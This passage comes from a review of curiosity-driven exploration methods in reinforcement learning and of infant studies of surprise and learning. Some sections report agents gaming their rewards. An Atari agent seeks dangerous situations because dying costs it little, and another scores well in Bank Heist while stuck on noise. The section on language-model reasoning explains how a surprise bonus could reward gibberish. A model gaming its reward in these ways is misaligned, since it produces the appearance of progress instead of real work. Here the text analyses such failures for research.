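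In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, agents trained with RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for agents trained with a reward based on predicting the next image's features and 4,753 for humans. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and even agents with no task reward found more than half. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed.

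RND helped less in some other games. In Private Eye it scored 8,666, compared with 105 without curiosity and 69,571 for an average human. It made little difference in Solaris, and no agent scored any points in Pitfall!.

Once an RND agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and still look new to it. The set-up may also have encouraged this behaviour, because curiosity rewards after a "game over" still counted towards the agent's total, so it lost little by dying.

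RND also fails to reward long-term plans. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, although it could earn points immediately by using them elsewhere. The curiosity reward for saving the keys is too small to make up for losing those points.

Noise can still trap an RND agent if it has enough variety. A black-and-white screen of 84 by 84 pixels has $2^{7056}$ possible images, so an agent watching static never sees the same one twice. The reward fades only if the predictor learns to match the target network's output on static it hasn't seen. But RND also works only if the predictor doesn't generalize too well, because a perfect copy of the target network would make no errors even in a room the agent had never entered.

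Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* by adding an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with small photographs from a large collection. The RND agent got trapped. They suggest that it can escape only if the trap has few images.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five models, each with different initial weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. With $K$ models $f_k$ and their average prediction $\bar{f}$, the reward is

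$$r_t^i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert f_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar{f}(s_t,a_t) \right\rVert^2.$$

The models' predictions differ in unexplored places and converge with more data. This also happens with the television, where each model ends up predicting the average of the ten pictures. The predictions are all wrong in the same way, so the reward disappears. If each model records how often each picture appeared in its own sample of $n$ presses, the squared prediction error stays near 0.9, but the disagreement is only about $0.9/n$, or 0.009 after a hundred presses.

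In the maze with the television, agents rewarded for disagreement did better than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The agents rewarded for disagreement also scored higher in Atari games with sticky actions, though they started more slowly in Pong.

Because this reward doesn't depend on what happens next, the agent can calculate, before acting, how changing its action would change the reward. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm without trial-and-error reinforcement learning. After 700 interactions, about 67% of the arm's actions touched objects it had never seen before, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error. The arm rewarded for prediction error learned by trial and error, so the training method may explain part of the gap.

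Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined disagreement with planning. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses its world model to imagine the results of its actions and looks for places where its predictive models will disagree. They show that this disagreement approximates expected information gain. The models assume the same amount of randomness everywhere, so the reward depends only on how much their predictions differ. The agent is therefore rewarded for learning the average outcome, but not for learning how much outcomes vary.

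Plan2Explore first explored simulated bodies, such as a walker and a cheetah, with no task. It then had to learn a task inside its world model, without further practice. It averaged 564 out of 1,000 over 20 tasks, compared with 489 for an agent that had explored using prediction error, 342 for one that had acted at random, and 695 for one that had the task reward from the start. Plan2Explore beat the prediction-error agent on only 12 of the 20 tasks, and about half of its average lead came from a single task, swinging up a pendulum (793 against 57). Sekar and colleagues did not test it with noise.

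Disagreement is still in use. *InDRiVE* (2025), for example, uses it to train a world model for driving before the agent has a task. But in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) warn that ensembles are hard to train with large networks and that the models often agree too soon. The agent then stops exploring things it has not yet learned.

### Subtracting the expected noise

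Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the prediction error but subtracted an estimate of how much of it noise would cause. Their network gives two numbers for each pixel $j$ of the next image, a prediction $\hat{s}_j$ and an expected squared error $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$. Over $D$ pixels, the reward is

$$r_t^i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j-\hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}_j^2\right].$$

If a pixel is randomly black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. Once the network has learned to predict that error, the reward with $\eta = 1$ is zero.

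To learn the second number, the network minimizes

$$\frac{(s_j-\hat{s}_j)^2}{2\hat{\sigma}_j^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}_j^2.$$

Expecting more noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best balance is to set $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$ to the average squared error divided by $\lambda$. In the two video games, where $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the method therefore subtracts about twice that average, so noise lowers the agent's reward instead of leaving it unchanged.

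This calculation doesn't identify the cause of an error. If a pattern is hard but learnable, the noise estimate can rise to account for the errors before the network has learned the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not be exact and that the estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where they matter most to curiosity-driven exploration.

In a grid maze with a television, the agent using the new method explored almost as well as it did without one, while an agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error did far worse. When photographs were added to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the new method beat both RND and ICM. Without the photographs, RND and ICM did better, probably because the new method predicted raw pixels.

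The game Bank Heist contains an unintended noisy-TV trap. Whenever the player's car leaves a maze and enters again, the banks reappear in random places, and the player can drop dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. An ICM agent with no task reward kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite. This raised its score because banks sometimes reappeared under the car. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the expected noise, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. A high score is therefore poor evidence of exploration, at least in this game.

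### Distance from what the agent remembers

Savinov and colleagues reward an agent for reaching places that are many steps away from anything it remembers. A network learns from the agent's own travels to judge whether it could get from one observation to another within $k$ steps. The agent compares each new observation with a memory of earlier ones and receives

$$b = \alpha(\beta - C),$$

where $C$ is close to 1 if the new observation is within easy reach of the memory and close to 0 if it is not. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the scale and the point at which the bonus becomes positive. The agent adds an observation to its memory only if the bonus is high enough, and the memory starts empty in each episode.

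Changing the channel should then earn no reward, because every picture is one step away from the previous one. In 3D mazes with no task reward, the agent covered at least four times as much area as the ICM agent that kept firing its gun. When there was a goal, the agent reached it at least twice as often.

The reward measures how far the agent travels, though, rather than how much it learns. A shelf of books within arm's reach would earn the agent little reward, since it could open any of them in a step or two, while a long walk to an empty room would earn it a lot. Because the memory starts empty each time, the agent can also earn the same bonuses again in places it already knows perfectly.

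### Accounting for chance in hindsight

*BYOL-Explore* (2022) returned to prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. It predicts features of future images that the agent learns as it explores, and the reward is

$$r_t^i = \left\lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the list of features and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ the prediction. A slowly changing copy of the feature network supplies the targets, so that they don't shift too quickly. According to Jarrett and colleagues, this simple design reached superhuman scores on hard Atari games. One might hope that the features would leave out noise, but nothing guarantees it.

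Jarrett and colleagues' fix for the noisy-TV problem starts from a game of dice. Someone who knows the rules bets on a six and loses. They couldn't have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed one to five, which fully explains it. They have nothing more to learn about the rules, whereas someone who didn't know them would still be puzzled.

Their agent therefore learns a summary $Z$ of whatever chance contributed to an outcome. A second network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the earlier situation, the action and $Z$. The reward is

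$$r_t^i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\text{reconstruction error}) + (\text{dependence of } Z \text{ on the situation and action}).$$

Without the second term, $Z$ could be a copy of the outcome, and the agent would never find anything interesting. For the television, a suitable $Z$ is the picture that a press *would* bring up, which doesn't depend on whether the agent presses. Given that picture, the agent can reconstruct what it saw.

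Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\lambda$, the new reward is at least the divergence between the world and the agent's model, and that it falls to zero if the networks learn perfectly. But their working system only estimates the second term, and the estimate can be too low, so the guarantee does not fully apply to that system.

BYOL-Hindsight was tested in a small maze where the agent had no task and saw only the area around it. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, RND and BYOL-Hindsight all explored the whole maze. When some obstacles moved at random, BYOL-Explore got stuck watching them. In a version where doing nothing filled the agent's view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore did nothing for the rest of the run, and RND also did much worse. BYOL-Hindsight explored as well as before in both cases.

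In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. BYOL-Hindsight also did better in most of the ten hardest Atari games, but Jarrett and colleagues ran each of those experiments only once. They also report much higher scores in Bank Heist. Those scores are hard to interpret, since Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent could score well in that game *because* it was stuck.

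### Comparisons since 2025

In 2025, Hou and colleagues compared several of these methods in the version of Mountain Car where a control freezes the car and shows random numbers. They also included EDT and EME, two recent methods related to Savinov's. EDT rewards distance in time from remembered states, and EME uses a learned measure of how different two states are.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
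|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| EDT | 82% | 54% |
| EME | 89% | 32% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Aleatoric subtraction | 33% | 13% |
| Inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |

Disagreement did best of these six, and aleatoric subtraction did badly even without noise. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and some methods' results varied widely between runs. The task may also favor ensembles, because a car with just a position and a speed is much easier to model than camera images. Hou and colleagues were presenting a rival reward based on learning progress, so they had no particular reason to tune the older methods well.

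In a test with handwritten digits, some images always led to the same image and others to a random one. Aleatoric subtraction needed about 400 training steps before it stopped rewarding the two kinds differently, while EDT kept rewarding the ones with random outcomes more.

The best reward may depend on how random the environment is. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) trained agents with world models in simple environments and found that novelty and information gain worked best when nothing was random. In random environments, empowerment worked better, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what it will observe. Combining information gain with empowerment was generally at least as good as using either alone.

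But ignoring noise does not guarantee useful exploration. Viteri and colleagues prove that in their alarm machine, an agent maximizing empowerment over the long run skips the inspection and keeps the display, because the buttons control its digits. An agent given one standard bonus for rarely seen observations also keeps the display if it plans 64 or more steps ahead, because the display offers more variety.

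### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used curiosity bonuses to train language models to reason. In the usual method, the model writes a solution and a program checks the final answer. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that when correct answers are the only source of reward, models explore too little and their progress can stall or reverse.

The model's "environment" here is mostly its own writing, so novelty has to mean something different than it does in a maze:

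- Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward text that the model itself considers improbable. They add a second bonus when several estimates of how well the answer will score disagree, which resembles ensemble disagreement.
- *Reasoning with Exploration* gives extra weight to points where the model is undecided about what to write next.
- *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards differences between whole lines of reasoning, since models can vary their wording without trying a new approach.
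- *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) has another language model score each solution for creativity and effort, ignoring whether it is correct.

*Reasoning with Exploration* reports substantial improvements, even when the model gets many attempts at each problem and needs only one to succeed. This suggests that the bonus helps models solve problems they couldn't solve before, in addition to making them more reliable on those they could. Dai and colleagues argue mathematically that their bonus for improbable text discourages confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers. They also find that ordinary training can damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. This could weaken their bonus, which relies on the model's probabilities.

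Gibberish is a text equivalent of the noisy TV. A model that chose each piece of text at random from 100,000 options would produce nearly 17 bits of surprise per piece, however long it trained. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, plus a bonus of a tenth of a point per bit of average surprise. A correct solution in ordinary prose, at one bit per piece, would earn 1.1 points, while gibberish would earn about 1.7 from the bonus alone.

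Capping the bonus at half a point would make the correct solution worth more than gibberish. But on a problem the model never solves, gibberish would still earn 0.5 and an honest attempt only 0.1. A bonus for surprise is therefore most likely to reward gibberish on the hardest problems, where exploration matters most.

Some published designs guard against this kind of failure. *Reasoning with Exploration* caps its bonus and keeps training from directly raising the model's uncertainty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* balances its creativity score against correctness, explicitly to stop the model from exploiting the score. A designer can't just forbid improbable text, because an unexpected "wait" may begin a useful check. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) makes this point in its title.

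### What each method assumes

| Method | What it rewards | What it assumes | What still misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation | Images unlike earlier ones | The predictor is accurate only on familiar kinds of image | Noise with great variety; rare dangers |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between models' predictions | The models agree only once they have learned | Noise at first; models that agree too soon |
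| Aleatoric subtraction | Error beyond the expected noise | The network can estimate noise separately | Hard patterns that look like noise; unfamiliar places |
| Episodic reachability | Observations many steps from memory | Distance is a good sign of novelty | Remote places with nothing to learn |
| BYOL-Explore | Error in predicting learned features | The features leave out noise | Random movement; noise on demand |
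| Hindsight curiosity | Error that chance does not explain | The agent can separate chance from rules | Poor estimates of what was due to chance |
| Surprise bonus for language models | Text the model considers improbable | Correct answers earn more than the bonus | Gibberish on problems the model cannot solve |

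## Experiments with rewards for learning progress

Most methods for filtering out noise reward a proxy for learning, such as novelty or distance. Other researchers have followed Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal more closely and rewarded improvement itself, by comparing how well an agent predicts or performs before and after it learns. Their experiments are the most direct engineering tests of his idea, although each group measures progress differently.

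### Why progress is harder to measure than error

An agent can measure its error after a single observation, but progress is the difference between two errors, and is often tiny compared with the random variation in both. Suppose an agent's error on some activity averages 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from one attempt to the next, and a round of learning lowers the average to 0.99. The agent needs about 100 attempts to estimate its average error to within 10%. To detect the improvement with the same confidence, it needs about 20,000 attempts before the round of learning and another 20,000 after it. By then it will have learned more, so the estimate will be out of date.

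The agent also has to know how well an earlier version of its model would have done. It can keep an old copy of the model, which takes memory, or a record of old errors, which may come from situations unlike the current one.

Ideally, the reward would measure improvement on everything the agent might need to predict. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can't know what that includes, and that testing its model on a broad sample after every step would take too much computation. Practical systems therefore measure progress on whatever the agent has been observing.

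### Robots that follow the steepest fall in error

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain how comparing a robot's current errors with its earlier ones can give a false measure of learning progress. Suppose a robot has an average error of 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.2 when it follows a light with its camera. If it switches from gripping to following, its error falls by 0.6 although it has learned nothing. Such a fall can be larger than any real improvement, so the robot may learn to seek sudden switches between activities.

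They also criticize the 1991 method of comparing the error on a situation just before and just after one experience of it. A single comparison depends too much on chance. The method also fails for a learner that memorizes each experience immediately, because the learner's error drops to zero even if the experience was pure noise.

Their own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares each activity only with itself. The robot stores every experience: what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region. When a region gets too full, the system divides it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting, and picks the value that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. The learning progress in a region after its $n$th experience is

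$$L_n = \bar{e}_{n-15} - \bar{e}_n,$$

where $\bar{e}_n$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors. The robot usually chooses an action from the region with the most progress, and sometimes acts at random so that it can notice progress elsewhere.

In the first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sound. At each step the robot set its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, then predicted its distance from the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move randomly. Another made it jump onto the robot, so the distance was always about zero. A third made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove.

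The robot had no prior information about these ranges. After about 250 steps it mostly made the toy jump, and once it could predict the result, it switched to the pitches that made the toy stop. It rarely chose the random range. Over 100 simulations, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and its final predictions were slightly better. In a typical run, though, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, while the curious one was still practicing in the easy range.

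In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, bash or just look at. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. The researchers did not program this order, though they did choose the toys and the robot's three basic movements.

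### Automated curricula and attention

Dividing experience into regions works well for a robot with a few sensors, but it is hard to do with high-dimensional data. With a neural network, it is simpler to run an old and a new copy of the model on the same observation $o$ and reward

$$r = \log_2 \frac{q_{\text{new}}(o)}{q_{\text{old}}(o)},$$

where $q$ is the probability that each copy gives to what happened. If the new copy makes the observation twice as likely, the agent earns one bit. Kim and colleagues trace this measure to two papers from 2017, one of them by Graves and colleagues on automated curricula, in which the learner's own progress decides what it practices next.

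The age of the old copy is hard to choose. A copy from one update ago is nearly identical to the new one, so the agent may give up on anything that takes a while to learn. A much older copy makes the agent too optimistic, because it is still rewarded for progress that has ended. An agent that always compares itself with its state $\delta$ updates ago also has to store every version in between, and Kim and colleagues found it impractical to store more than three.

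They replaced the old copy with a blend of all earlier versions. After each update, the parameters of the blend move slightly towards the current ones,

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9995$, the blend mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates or so, but needs only as much memory as one extra model.

They tested this reward, which they call γ-Progress, by placing an agent in the middle of a virtual room. The agent could turn to face one of four areas, each with one or two balls. In one version of the room, the first area had a ball that stayed still, the second a ball that went back and forth, and the third a ball that moved randomly. The balls in the fourth area acted like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. In a noisier version, three of the four areas had balls that moved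 randomly. The agent received the positions of the balls directly, so it did not have to interpret images.

The table gives each agent's final accuracy (one divided by its final error) relative to an agent that turned at random. The last column counts how often the agent fixated on the random balls across eight versions of the lifelike behavior.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise |
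|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the last update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random Network Distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The γ-Progress agent looked at the lifelike balls early on, then looked at them less as its predictions became accurate, much as Schmidhuber's theory predicts. The agent that compared its model with the version from the previous update also avoided noise, but in seven of eight cases it showed no clear preference for anything.

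Disagreement did badly here, possibly because Kim and colleagues could fit only three models in memory. It was the best of the older methods when Hou and colleagues added noise to Mountain Car. Kim and colleagues' performance graphs show only the best five of ten runs for each method, so readers can learn little from them about how often each method fails.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a second model to predict how wrong the old model would have been, so the old model doesn't have to be stored. They took the idea of rewarding progress from a 2021 study of how people explore.

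The first model, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. After each step, the agent calculates the mean squared error of this prediction, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a short list. Every $N$ steps, it retrains the dynamics model. At the same time, it trains the error model $g$ on the list, which contains errors that the dynamics model made *before* the update. The reward is

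$$r_t^i = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t,$$

the error that the agent would have expected from the old model minus the error that the new model made.

If the error model predicts a mean squared error of 0.5 and the new model's error is 0.25, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the new model's error is higher than predicted, the reward is negative. With a noisy television, some pictures are harder to predict than others, so individual rewards vary. But once the agent has learned the average picture, updates no longer improve its predictions and the rewards average zero.

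Hou and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the reward satisfies

$$r^i \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{IG},$$

where IG is the information gain and $c$ is a positive constant. Under a further technical condition, the reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. They conclude that a larger reward indicates more learning, but the theorem sets only a minimum. One observation could earn a higher reward than another and still carry less information.

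The proof also assumes that noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, but a television makes one place much noisier than the rest. The reward in the proof averages over all the models the agent considered possible beforehand, while the real agent has one previous model and a network that estimates its errors.

They also argue that the error model is necessary, because a direct comparison with one earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Their counterexample requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the updated one. This can't happen if the updated model is the best possible fit, as they recommend, so the argument applies only when training doesn't reach that fit.

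The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. In the handwritten-digit experiment, LPM rewarded predictable and random changes about equally from the start. Both rewards fell to zero after about 150 training steps, much sooner than with aleatoric subtraction.

The 3D maze had three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, and the agent had no task. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. LPM visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. Without noise, the distance-based method EDT was narrowly ahead with 1,276. Averaged over all three versions, LPM visited 7.6% more places than the next-best method.

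In Mountain Car, noise reduced LPM's coverage from 77% to 67%, a smaller drop than with any other method. But without noise, LPM covered less than ensemble disagreement did, and with so few runs, its narrow lead under noise could be due to chance.

The Atari agents received both game points and a curiosity reward. In the noisy versions, they saw a random photograph whenever they did nothing. LPM came first in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the best method in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, lost its entire score in the noisy version. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM was scoring points within 20 million steps, while the other methods took more than 40 million to do comparably well. LPM's curiosity reward fell as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the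 agent reached an unfamiliar area.

### When the loss stands still

A network's loss is only an indirect sign of what it is learning. Blad and colleagues point out that the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop abruptly, or rise for a while before the network improves. A reward for falling loss would count the flat period as no progress and the rise as negative progress, even if the network was learning something useful throughout.

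Their alternative, Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), looks for progress in the model's parameters. Each training example produces a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error on that example. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. When examples share a learnable pattern, their gradients keep pushing the parameters the same way, and the pushes add up. Gradients from noise point in different directions and mostly cancel. If $g_i$ is an example's gradient for parameter $i$ and $m_i$ is the momentum, the reward is

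$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left| \frac{g_i\, m_i}{s_i} \right|,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $s_i$, usually the average squared gradient, puts them on a similar scale.

In a model with a single parameter, a learnable pattern that always gives a gradient of 0.5 also has a momentum of 0.5, so it scores $0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 1$. Noise that gives gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ at random typically has a momentum of around 0.02 with the averaging period that Blad and colleagues use. Its score is therefore also around 0.02, even though its gradients are twice as large as the pattern's.

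GMC was tested in the experiment where an agent chooses which images a classifier trains on. When the labels were noise, the classifier's error on color photographs was 1% lower with GMC than with random choice. The reward for prediction error had made it much higher, and a simple reward for changes in each group's average loss raised it by 2%. When the labels were arbitrary but fixed, the agent using GMC first chose images from the groups that were improving fastest, but the classifier learned the photographs no faster than with random choice. In this experiment, GMC's main benefit was avoiding the harm that a reward for error can do.

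GMC helped more in MiniGrid, where it was the score that let an agent with ICM's features get through the chain of six rooms.

These experiments do not test the objection that motivated GMC. With the images, GMC and the simple loss-based reward favored the groups in the same order, so there was no case in which the loss stalled while learning continued. Blad and colleagues acknowledge this. They also didn't try LPM in MiniGrid, because LPM's second network would have changed more than the reward.

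### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

An agent that sets its own goals has to work out which ones it is getting better at. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this with a small language model that acts in a text world called Little-Zoo. The agent can pick things up and can grow plants if it has water, herbivores if it has plants, and carnivores if it has herbivores. Each goal combines an instruction with the available objects, and most combinations are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water.

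The agent had 25,000 goals. About 20,000 were impossible, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. The impossible goals serve as the noisy TV, because the agent can work on them forever without improving.

In 500,000 attempts, the agent could try each goal only 20 times on average, which is too few to track progress on each one separately. MAGELLAN therefore trains a second version of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from a description of the goal. When the agent succeeds at one goal, the prediction also rises for goals with similar descriptions. The estimated progress on a goal $g$ is

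$$\left| C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \right|,$$

the change in the predicted chance of success. The agent picks goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random choices that shrinks from 100% to 20%. For an impossible goal, both predictions are close to zero, and so is the progress.

MAGELLAN's formula uses the size of the change in competence but not its sign, so the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at. Schmidhuber's formula would subtract reward for this forgetting. But the MAGELLAN agent can't gain reward by forgetting on purpose, because progress only determines which goals it practices, and its reward still comes from achieving them.

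The MAGELLAN agent reached at least 90% success in all four categories of possible goals, unlike agents that chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately. An agent that tracked progress in groups defined by experts learned faster, but the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to avoid. On goals the agent had never practiced, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 53 for the method that tracked goals separately and 9 for the expert groups.

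Gaven and colleagues used a model with only 248 million parameters in a world without randomness, and they advise against generalizing their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

### The gap between learning progress and compression progress

Strictly speaking, none of these systems measures compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that compression progress includes the size of the model, while learning progress does not and can mean improvement on any chosen measure.

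Blad and colleagues' fixed labels show how a network can make learning progress without compression progress. Suppose each image has a permanent label, drawn at random from four possibilities. A network that memorizes the label saves two bits whenever it sees the image, so its loss falls and it appears to be making progress. But the network also has to store the label, which takes two bits, so the total description gets no shorter. Blad and colleagues say that GMC does not distinguish memorization from more useful learning.

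Scoring an agent on new observations partly solves this problem, since memorizing old static doesn't help predict new static. LPM does this, and its reward is also fairly close to a count of bits. If errors follow a bell curve, halving the mean squared error shortens the code for each predicted number by half a bit. MAGELLAN is further from Schmidhuber's definition because it measures progress by success rate rather than code length.

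LPM's logarithm creates a different problem, because a fall in error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 earns as much reward as a fall from 0.5 to 0.25. In principle, an agent could keep earning reward from a blank wall as long as its tiny errors kept halving. This did not happen with the handwritten digits, where the reward soon reached zero.

Another difference is that Schmidhuber's formula rewards a better explanation of the past, while LPM rewards only better predictions of new observations. This would protect an LPM agent from Yudkowsky's key-revealing machine, because the seed for the last stream does not help predict the next one. For the same reason, an LPM agent that found a formula for a century of eclipse records would get no reward until it could use the formula to predict something new.

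### From games to a universal drive

These experiments show that a neural network can estimate its own progress with little enough computation to use it as a reward, and that this reward helps an agent avoid getting stuck on noise that would trap an agent seeking surprise. They don't show that progress is the best reward in every environment. Without noise, four of the six rival methods explored more of Mountain Car than LPM did. Most of the comparisons also come from researchers introducing one of the methods.

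Viteri and colleagues point out that a good measure of progress also doesn't guarantee that the agent will have the most informative experiences available. The robots in the toy experiment, for instance, considered only the progress they expected from their next action.

A universal drive would also have to work for subjects that take years to learn. All these systems estimate progress from recent changes, over windows ranging from a few updates to a few thousand. If a student spent months on the basics of a language before understanding a single conversation, such a system might measure no more progress than if the student had been watching static.

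## Studies of curiosity and beauty in people

Rewards for learning progress help artificial agents avoid noise, but that doesn't show that people seek progress. Schmidhuber wanted psychologists to ask people how rewarding a prediction task felt as they got better at it, and neuroscientists to look for the source of that reward in the brain. Most researchers have instead measured how long infants look at a display or which tasks adults choose, and these measures are better evidence of attention than of enjoyment.

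### Infants and medium surprise

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed infants aged seven and eight months a box on a screen that opened repeatedly, sometimes with a toy inside. The chance of seeing the toy varied from box to box, between 0 and 100%. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for a second, and an eye-tracker recorded when that happened.

The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner who had counted the earlier ones. The 42 infants were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a probability of about 42%. They looked away more often when an event was much more or much less predictable. A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, gave the same U-shaped curve. The effect was small in the first experiment, where an increase of one standard deviation in squared complexity, their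 measure, raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In the second experiment, the same increase raised it by as much as 43%.

Preferring medium surprise differs from preferring compression progress. Suppose a box contains the toy half the time. However long the infants watch, each opening carries about one bit of surprise, which is close to their favorite level. But an infant who has learned the odds can make no more compression progress, so on Schmidhuber's theory this box should become as boring as one that is always empty.

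If infants want to learn, they should be less likely to look away while the odds are still uncertain. In the first experiment, adding the ideal learner's uncertainty to the analysis did not improve predictions of when infants would look away. In the second, infants were slightly more likely to look away when uncertainty was higher, though this could easily be chance.

### Infants and information gain

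*Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) compared surprise and learning directly. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners. In each sequence, it appeared in one particular corner with a probability of 60, 80 or 100%, and infants could learn which. The researchers measured information gain by how much each appearance would change the probabilities an ideal learner assigned to the corners.

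The table shows how this differs from surprise. The learner starts by giving each corner a 25% chance and raises corner A to 40% after the shape appears there once. The last two rows are alternatives that follow ten appearances in A.

| Event | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance, in A | 2.0 bits | 0.078 bits |
| Eleventh appearance, in A again | 0.3 bits | 0.001 bits |
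| Eleventh appearance, in B instead | 3.8 bits | 0.034 bits |

The late appearance in B is almost twice as surprising as the first appearance in A but less than half as informative. Poli and colleagues found that surprise, predictability and learning progress all helped explain where and how long the infants looked. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) report in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* that information gain was the strongest of the three.

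De Boer and colleagues analyzed data from 60 children who had done this task at eight months. The infants looked longer at more informative appearances. They also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable, and this effect was nearly as strong. Surprise had no reliable effect.

Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, analyzed 73 infants and found that they were less likely to look away from the screen when there was more to learn. But they spent less time looking at the more informative appearances, the opposite of the 2025 result. They were also slower to move their eyes to those appearances, which would leave less time to look at them. The 2025 analysis adjusted for this delay, which may explain part of the conflict. The 2023 and 2025 studies drew on the same 90 infants, 50 of whom came from the 2020 study,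 so the three papers are not three independent tests.

The 2023 study also found that infants learned that most of the information came early in each sequence. After several sequences, they treated the later appearances as less informative. Schmidhuber's controller should do something similar, since it has to learn which experiences will bring progress.

None of the sequences was pure noise, so this task can't show whether infants would look away from a noisy TV. Longer looking may also reflect the time it takes to absorb new information rather than pleasure in it. *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* measured the pupils of elementary school children as they learned how objects displace water. It reports that pupil responses followed the change in a child's beliefs, but only for children who had made an explicit prediction beforehand.

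De Boer and colleagues also tested whether the infants who responded most to information had higher IQs three years later. They found no relationship in their preregistered linear analysis. A more flexible model explained 22% of the variation in IQ, mostly because of a relationship among the 20 most responsive infants.

### Adults who choose what to learn

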